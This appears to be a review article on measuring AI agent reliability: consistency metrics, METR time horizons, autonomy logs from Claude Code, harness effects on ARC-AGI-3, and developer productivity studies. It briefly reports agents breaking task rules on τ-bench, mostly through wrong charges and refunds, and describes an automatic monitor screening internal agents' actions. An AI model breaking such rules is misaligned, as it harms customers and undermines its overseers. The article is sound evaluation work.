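| Always solves the same nine in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

A programmer who can identify a correct answer with automatic tests cares about pass@k, because failed attempts waste only time and money. A company whose agent answers customers cares more about pass^k, since each customer gets one attempt. The programmer and the company may therefore be better served by different agents.

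Outcome consistency comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

The evaluator then averages this over all tasks. For example, an airline agent that correctly approves the same refund request in three of five attempts has a consistency of 0.04 on that request. An agent that fails every task every time scores 1, so consistency is only useful alongside a success rate. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early preprint of the paper. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects it, so consistency figures from the preprint are unsafe to reuse.

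All of these measures need repeated runs, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If an agent passes a task in four of five runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^3 is 40%, because only four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain no failure. Cubing the 0.8 pass rate instead gives 51%. Using few runs also inflates measured outcome consistency. An agent whose result on every task is a coin toss has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because chance produces uneven splits between passes and failures.

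### Twelve metrics in four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators look at more than average performance. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they measure with twelve metrics.

Consistency covers an agent's actions and use of resources as well as its outcomes. If a coding agent reads a file, edits it and runs a test on one attempt, but runs the test before reading and editing on the next, it gets a perfect score for the mix of actions but only 0.33 for their sequence, because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes to a list of three actions. This difference could matter to someone auditing the agent's work.

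Robustness is the share of an agent's success rate that remains when conditions change. The researchers make tools fail, alter data formats, or reword the user's request. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, and so does one that drops from 20% to 15%.

Predictability depends on the confidence an agent reports. An agent that solves 90% of its tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, which means its confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Out of 100 answers, it gets ten wrong, and a person with time to check 20 would catch two of them on average. If the agent were least confident about the ten it got wrong, checking the 20 answers with the lowest confidence would catch all ten.

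Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how serious the violations are. The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a severe one counts 1. Because the score relies on an average, it can't distinguish rare severe violations from more frequent minor ones. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

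The researchers tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that includes browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Another group had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. They also tested five paraphrases of each instruction and ran the tasks with a 20% chance of tool faults.

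### Which parts of reliability improved

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model. Repeated runs differed even at zero temperature, because small numerical differences arise when a server handles other requests at the same time. Estimating consistency from five runs inflates it, so the true consistency was probably even lower.

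Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The scoring may also explain part of the result, because a weak model fails many hard tasks every time and the consistency formula gives those repeated failures the maximum score. Comparing models only on tasks where they have similar success rates would separate the two explanations.

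Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but they differed much more in how they handled paraphrased instructions. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", but an agent may help only one of them. Reworded requests are far more common than broken tools, so a benchmark with one fixed wording for each task misses a weakness that many users would run into.

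Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A company can therefore have a better idea of how many answers are wrong without knowing which ones to check. Errors in the benchmark also affect these results, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The agents generally looked better calibrated on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors than on the full set of 50.

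The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

The overall score makes progress look slower than some of the individual metrics do, because it leaves out safety, which improved, and two of its three robustness metrics were already near their maximum. However, it also partly depends on accuracy, because its predictability part is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and result. An agent that always reports its average success rate would score 0.79 if it solved 70% of its tasks and 0.91 if it solved 90%, even though its confidence would be equally useless for finding failures. The twelve separate metrics are better evidence than the overall trend.

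The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so its results may not apply to other kinds of work or to commercial agents. Language models judged the safety violations and may have made mistakes. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look steadier than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. On a 26-task test, a single task is worth almost four percentage points. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the same work, warns that an agent can be reliable on one type of task and unreliable on another, so a good reliability score from one benchmark may not transfer.

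Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will work, and evidence from those conditions. By this standard, "99% reliable" means little by itself. Unlike most benchmarks, they count an agent's behaviour as reliable if it recognises that it can't support an answer and passes the task to a person. A pass-or-fail test scores this the same as a wrong answer. They would also repeat the relevant tests whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change.

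Adding a second agent to check the first may help less when both are built on the same model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together. If the first agent makes a mistake 10% of the time, a checker that misses 10% of those mistakes reduces the rate of uncaught mistakes to 1%, but a checker that misses all of them leaves it at 10%.

### METR's time horizon

A success rate also depends on how hard the tasks are. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how long a task can be before an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

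To find the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

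A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve relating success rate to the logarithm of task length, so each halving of the length multiplies the odds of success by a constant. For Opus 4.5, the two horizons imply a constant of about 1.5. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 at 4 hours 49 minutes, 1.5 to 1 at half that length and 4 to 1 at 27 minutes. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, gives a horizon of about seven seconds.

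That last figure is not a reliable estimate, and it illustrates why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend heavily on a few faulty ones. If correct work is marked wrong on one task in 50, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If those two keep doubling together, Opus 4.5's successors will need about 3.4 doublings before their 80% horizon matches Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

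A 50% horizon also doesn't distinguish an agent that is erratic on every task from one that always fails the same tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, was in between. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If its success rate on that last third was 50%, its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have a pass^8 of 0.4%. A user who knew which tasks GPT-5 could do could therefore rely on it much more than its average success rate suggests.

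METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models when it introduced its current, larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. Most stayed within the earlier margins of error, but those margins are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Two models whose estimated horizons differ by an hour may therefore be equally capable.

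The newest models are too capable for even the larger task set to measure well. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's update log had no later entry when Metavert checked in October. Several capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published horizon on METR's page.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR timed knew as little about the background as a new employee would. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

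### Why a time horizon doesn't measure autonomy

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. METR rejects that reading of its result. A horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Autonomy, or how far a system works without human intervention, can be high when the work is easy. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of nearly a million agent actions on its public API from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether computer systems were working averaged 8.0, and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Fixing bugs in live web applications, usually a harder job, averaged 4.8. Anthropic treats these ratings as useful for comparing actions, not as exact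 measurements.

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), as summarised by Anthropic, define five levels named for the user's role, from operator to observer. Morris and colleagues (2024) treat autonomy as a choice about deployment, separate from capability. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, adds a second axis for how many agents are at work, from a single agent to a system that takes jobs from a queue and involves a person only when something fails.

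These levels are useful for describing what a product allows, but they don't show whether an agent is reliable enough for the freedom it has. If a user switches off every approval request, the agent will work at a high level of autonomy even if it ruins most of its work. Researchers need records of real use to find out how much freedom people give agents and how often they have to step in.

### Working time and interruptions in Claude Code

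Anthropic used records from Claude Code, its coding agent, to measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question, or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Turn length depends on several things besides autonomy. Anthropic offers a version of one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as fast. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes, with no change in how much the user supervised it. A stuck agent can also produce a long turn. When Anthropic categorized users' reasons for interrupting Claude, 17% of interruptions were because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

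Counting interventions has a different problem, because the result depends on which kind is counted. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. By that measure, experienced users give the agent more autonomy. But they also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which by itself would suggest they give it less. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and stop it when something goes wrong.

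Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of useful autonomy than turn length, since success rose as help declined. But a session isn't a fixed amount of work, so the average would also have fallen if people had begun splitting the same project into more sessions, even with no change in the agent. Counting interventions per completed task, for tasks of similar difficulty, would avoid that problem.

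Claude also stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A benchmark that forbids questions would miss this behaviour, and a measure of uninterrupted time would lower the agent's score for it. That lower score may be undeserved, because asking which of two designs the user prefers might prevent an hour of wasted work, but Anthropic notes that some of Claude's questions may be unnecessary.

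Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares turns in Claude Code with METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The turns are much shorter, but Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The comparison is weak support because an agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which is not far from the longest turns. Also, a user who wants the agent to succeed four times out of five would, on METR's original estimate, limit it to tasks of about 27 minutes. The steady growth in turn length is better support, because turn length didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users were slowly learning to trust the models they already had.

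All of these records come from one company's products, and most of the detailed ones concern programming. Claude did much of the classification, and when Anthropic checked it, it found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The estimate that 73% of actions involved a person in some way is therefore an upper limit.

### Human help with research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines success, difficulty and human help in one analysis. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had completed tasks for its research staff between January and July, and sorted the tasks by how long each would take a person. Success rates generally rose, but a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group.

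The second result means that the success rate includes tasks agents completed with human help. If agents succeeded on a hypothetical 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. Their success rate when working alone could be higher than that, because some people may have stepped in only to correct small details in work that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI's count doesn't distinguish a one-word clarification from a complete change of plan. To find the agents' solo success rate, OpenAI would have to run some of the same tasks without letting anyone intervene.

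The classifier could also affect the result. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the others, the published success rates are too high. OpenAI calls its measurement methods preliminary.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The frequent interventions are consistent with that definition, but would not be consistent with a claim that the system could do several days of research alone. OpenAI also estimated that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures agent activity, and would rise even if a researcher left ten agents running on jobs that all failed.

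### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic measured a similar change by estimating the share of its own AI research and development at each level of automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records and used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working entirely alone). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

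By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. Anthropic found no area at level 5.

The 26% figure is easy to overinterpret. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the work as "driven by" Claude, which leaves out the human supervisor. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI does a quarter of the tasks but people still have to do the slowest ones, progress may hardly speed up. The percentage depends on how one divides and weights the work. If Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100 but those take only a tenth of the staff's time, its share is 26% by task count and 10% by staff time.

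Epoch AI's scale is a first attempt. It covers more than sixty research tasks in six categories, and Epoch AI invited readers to point out tasks it had missed or described badly. A shared scale could eventually make it possible to compare companies. OpenAI also used Epoch AI's list of research activities, but it used the list to sort the text its agents produced, so its results still can't be compared with Anthropic's.

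Outsiders have reason to want checks on such figures. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and wording, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. The index avoids some of these problems by using work records, but Anthropic still chose the records and applied the scale. According to Ghaffary, the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to its employees' access. If they rated a sample of the same records without seeing Anthropic's ratings, the level of agreement would show how much the 26% depends on the rater.

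Automation on this scale also changes how people supervise agents. Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took place, and a second system referred about 50 of the most important cases to people each week. People may still review an agent's finished work, but no staff could approve each step taken by 30,000 agents.

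### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately, even though perfect accuracy would make this unnecessary. They accept that an agent that succeeds on 100% of tasks is perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer without being overconfident. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect and that evaluators keep writing harder tests as agents improve.

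The more often people use an agent, the closer to perfect it has to be. For any average success rate, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks and highest when the agent fails the same tasks every time.

| Average success | Eight in a row, failures spread evenly | 100 in a row, failures spread evenly | Any number in a row, same tasks always fail |
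|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 90% | 99.9% |

At a 99% success rate, the objection is nearly right for somebody who runs a task eight times, because the two kinds of agent differ by only seven percentage points. For a company that runs the same task 100 times, they differ by 62 points. Raising the success rate to 99.9% reduces that difference to about nine points.

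Some evidence also supports the objection. Calibration and safety improved as models became more capable, and METR's 80% horizon has grown along with its 50% horizon. On tasks of a fixed length, a more capable model should therefore fail less often. But the improvement may be slow. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 keeps its shape, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the odds of success on a 27-minute task by about 1.5. The first doubling raises the success rate from 80% to 86%, and reaching 99% takes about eight doublings. Developers might do better by working on reliability directly, which would make the curve steeper.

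Higher capability gives even less assurance about conditions outside the test. A model could solve every task as worded in the benchmark and still fail when a customer words the same task differently. A high success rate also doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of American aviation regulators, who aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. An average over a few hundred tasks could not confirm that a system meets that standard.

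How much reliability matters depends on how autonomously an agent works. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can get good use from an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, since a bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The same agent might be unacceptable if it issued refunds without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that work with less supervision. A company could apply this by requiring a certain pass^k on its own tasks before it stops reviewing each result, and by resuming review if failures became more frequent or more serious.

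## How deployment context changes results

An agent that meets a company's reliability standard in one setting may miss it in another, even with the same model, because four layers of context can change the result. The scaffold and tools determine what information the model can access and retain, and what actions it can take. The data and task mix determine how hard the work is and what counts as finished. The people who instruct the agent and check its work may be better at the job than the agent, or much worse. The organisation has to review, release and use the agent's output. A benchmark usually fixes the scaffold and the tasks, and leaves out the people and the organisation.

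### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000. Both harnesses control what the model remembers between moves, which is part of a scaffold's job.

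The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives Astra all the information it needs to solve a game, but Astra has to write visible notes about anything it will need later. If it works out that a red tile opens a door and doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations by summarising them (compaction).

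In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

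The harness also changed how much Astra gained from thinking longer. These are some of ARC Prize's results at different reasoning settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort made a difference of about three points with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100% have little room to rise. With the Standard harness, it made a difference of 45 points, and low effort did worse than none. Someone who saw the results for only one of them would draw the wrong conclusion about whether to pay for more reasoning with the other.

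Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which can be compared with the scores of other models that ARC Prize tested the same way, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features, which shows what a developer could get from it on these games by using them. The 37-point gap shows how much the harness matters for Astra, although the two scores come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points.

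Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% are not directly comparable because they were measured on different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points. The other 37 points of the 92-point difference come from changing Astra's harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, printed the comparison.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent test of models, which suits researchers who are comparing them. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings that customers use, which suits buyers who will use those settings. But if every company chose its own settings, the test would compare whole products. That fits Guo and colleagues' view that performance is a property of a model and its scaffold together. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and labels them.

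### Code that passes tests and code that projects accept

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request. Another person reviews it and merges it into the project if it is good enough. Coding benchmarks often replace that review with automatic tests, which can check whether the code works but not whether it has adequate documentation or follows the project's style.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and one still didn't do what the task required.

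Four submissions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If half of all passing submissions were acceptable, a sample of four would still contain no acceptable ones about 6% of the time. The agent might also have saved time even though none of the four was mergeable. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, but it calls its repair estimates very rough.

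In a larger follow-up by METR (2026), four active maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written pull requests to their own projects, covering 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections had more to do with the reviewer than with the code.

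METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of a model's changes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, down from 35 points before it, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

The acceptance rates in the two studies, zero and half, aren't directly comparable because the studies differed in their models, tasks and definitions of finished work. The follow-up included newer models, and its average human solution changed about 17 lines of code, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. METR also told the follow-up's maintainers to ignore missing tests, which were a problem in all four passing submissions in 2025.

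Agents in the follow-up had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 2025, so the rate for current models may be quite different. But the study does suggest that automatic tests can misrank models, because the tests don't measure code quality, and GPT-5's was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

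The effect of a coding tool can also vary between projects in the same company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company as they began using AI. Once they had started, the developers wrote about 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the increase in older repositories was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If those percentages held elsewhere, a company that does 80% of its work in new repositories would get about 38% more pull requests, and one that does 20% there would get about 18% more. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so their age may not be the cause.

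### What experienced developers gain from AI

A tool may help a newcomer more than an expert, even on the same project. METR tested AI with experts in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

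Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

Becker and colleagues used screen recordings, interviews and usage data to look for reasons why AI slowed developers down. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. The sample was too small to establish how much each factor mattered. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, programmers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster, but that task required no knowledge of an existing project.

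The trial also shows that measuring output instead of time can reverse a study's result. For tasks of the same expected length, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a large gain, even though the work took longer.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include no effect and a slowdown. The interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

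METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't help with the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only the other six tasks, the experiment will show none. Lower pay probably discouraged participation too, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task took.

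METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. Asking developers directly doesn't solve the problem, because the first trial showed that they can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported a median threefold increase in speed. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial's result, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

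Experience with the tools may also matter. In a study by He and colleagues, developers wrote about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months of using AI as they had before, and about twice as many after nine. The models were also improving, so the nine-month figure doesn't prove that practice caused the increase. The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers, and largest for managers, many of whom had written little code before. The METR trial found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that may have been too little time.

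### More code for the same reviewers

In June 2025, the company studied by He and colleagues gave its engineers a target of doubling merged pull requests per person within a year, and it placed no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 they had submitted in early 2025.

AI may not account for the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. This comparison would remove the effect of a company-wide change, such as everyone splitting their work into smaller pull requests. It reduced the estimated gain from 2.09 to 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and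 colleagues argue that those methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mainly by changing how it reviewed code:

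| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

It is unclear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes stayed about the same or declined a little. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a steady merge rate is weak evidence if reviewers have become less strict, and a count of reversals misses service failures and hard-to-maintain code. A company that looked only at merged pull requests would see the gain in output but miss that people were checking less of it.

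Other organisations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors equal weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

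### From lines of code to releases

A pull request is an intermediate product, and users benefit only once a working version reaches them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through these later stages. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

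| Output per developer | Multiple of level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits thus came with a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had grown overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data are consistent with both explanations.

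Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks. AI speeds up writing code, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and prepare a release. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next, and an elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one can make up for too little of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If *X* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort available to turn it into a product, and both have equal weight for the sake of illustration, output is

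*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1, so that output (*Y*) is also 1. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code beyond that has almost no effect. Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. Once code is plentiful, a company gains more by easing the workload of the people at the next stage than by buying an agent that writes code even faster.

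The small increase in releases has other possible explanations. A release can contain one new feature or twenty, so the same number of releases may deliver more than before. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and people who adopt AI may differ from those who don't in ways that matching can't remove. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. The figures are good evidence that counts of code overstate what reaches users, but they don't show that the value of software rose by only 30%.

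The studies of developers conflict less sharply than their headline numbers suggest. The METR trial measured time on fixed tasks with early-2025 tools. The other two studies counted output, included later tools, and let developers choose different work. A developer could take longer on each task and still finish more tasks by running several agents at once.

### Whether a benchmark should hold context fixed

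Benchmarks have good reason to hold context fixed, because there are too many possible contexts to test. Just five options in each of the four layers would give 625 combinations. Even at the price of Astra's cheapest complete run on ARC-AGI-3, $17,332, testing one model in all of them would cost about $10.8 million. Fixing the context also lets other researchers repeat a result and, like choosing a metric in advance, limits selective reporting.

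A benchmark that tests models in only one context can still rank them correctly if a change of context affects every model equally. Suppose model X scores 70% and model Y scores 50%, and both lose ten points on messier tasks. X is still ahead, so a buyer who only needs to choose between them could have relied on the original test. METR objects to reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of the problems in real projects, not to using benchmarks to compare models.

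The ranking of models can change when they depend on the context in different ways. A harness that relies on written notes will favour a model that takes good notes, even if another model would do better with its reasoning preserved. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan et al., 2026), a survey of agents that work through a computer's command line, found that comparisons between matched systems came out differently on different benchmarks. It also notes that such comparisons often can't show which component made the difference. An evaluator can check whether the ranking changes by adding one more setting that resembles intended use, without testing hundreds of combinations. If the order stays the same, the fixed benchmark is probably good enough for choosing a model. If it changes, the evaluator should report both orders.

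Evaluators can standardise some parts of every layer of a deployment, but others appear only in real use. For example, testing a model with a second scaffold won't show whether a company has enough reviewers.

| Layer | What a test can standardise | What needs a field study |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Memory, available tools, reasoning effort, spending limits | How customers configure their own agents |
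| Data and tasks | The tasks, the files and the rules for accepting work | Which jobs people choose to give an agent |
| People | Instructions, reviewers' experience, time allowed for checking | Trust, habits and skills that develop over months |
| Organisation | Required approvals and a fixed number of reviewers | Backlogs, changes to review, and whether anyone uses the result |

Bin and colleagues recommend reporting the conditions in which an agent ran, along with records that others can replay. This is easy for the scaffold and the tasks, but people are harder to standardise. Maintainers, for example, rejected almost a third of code that had already been accepted. One alternative METR lists to letting developers choose their own work is to give everyone the same tasks and randomly allow half the participants to use AI. This prevents participants from withholding tasks, but makes the tasks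 less like their ordinary work.

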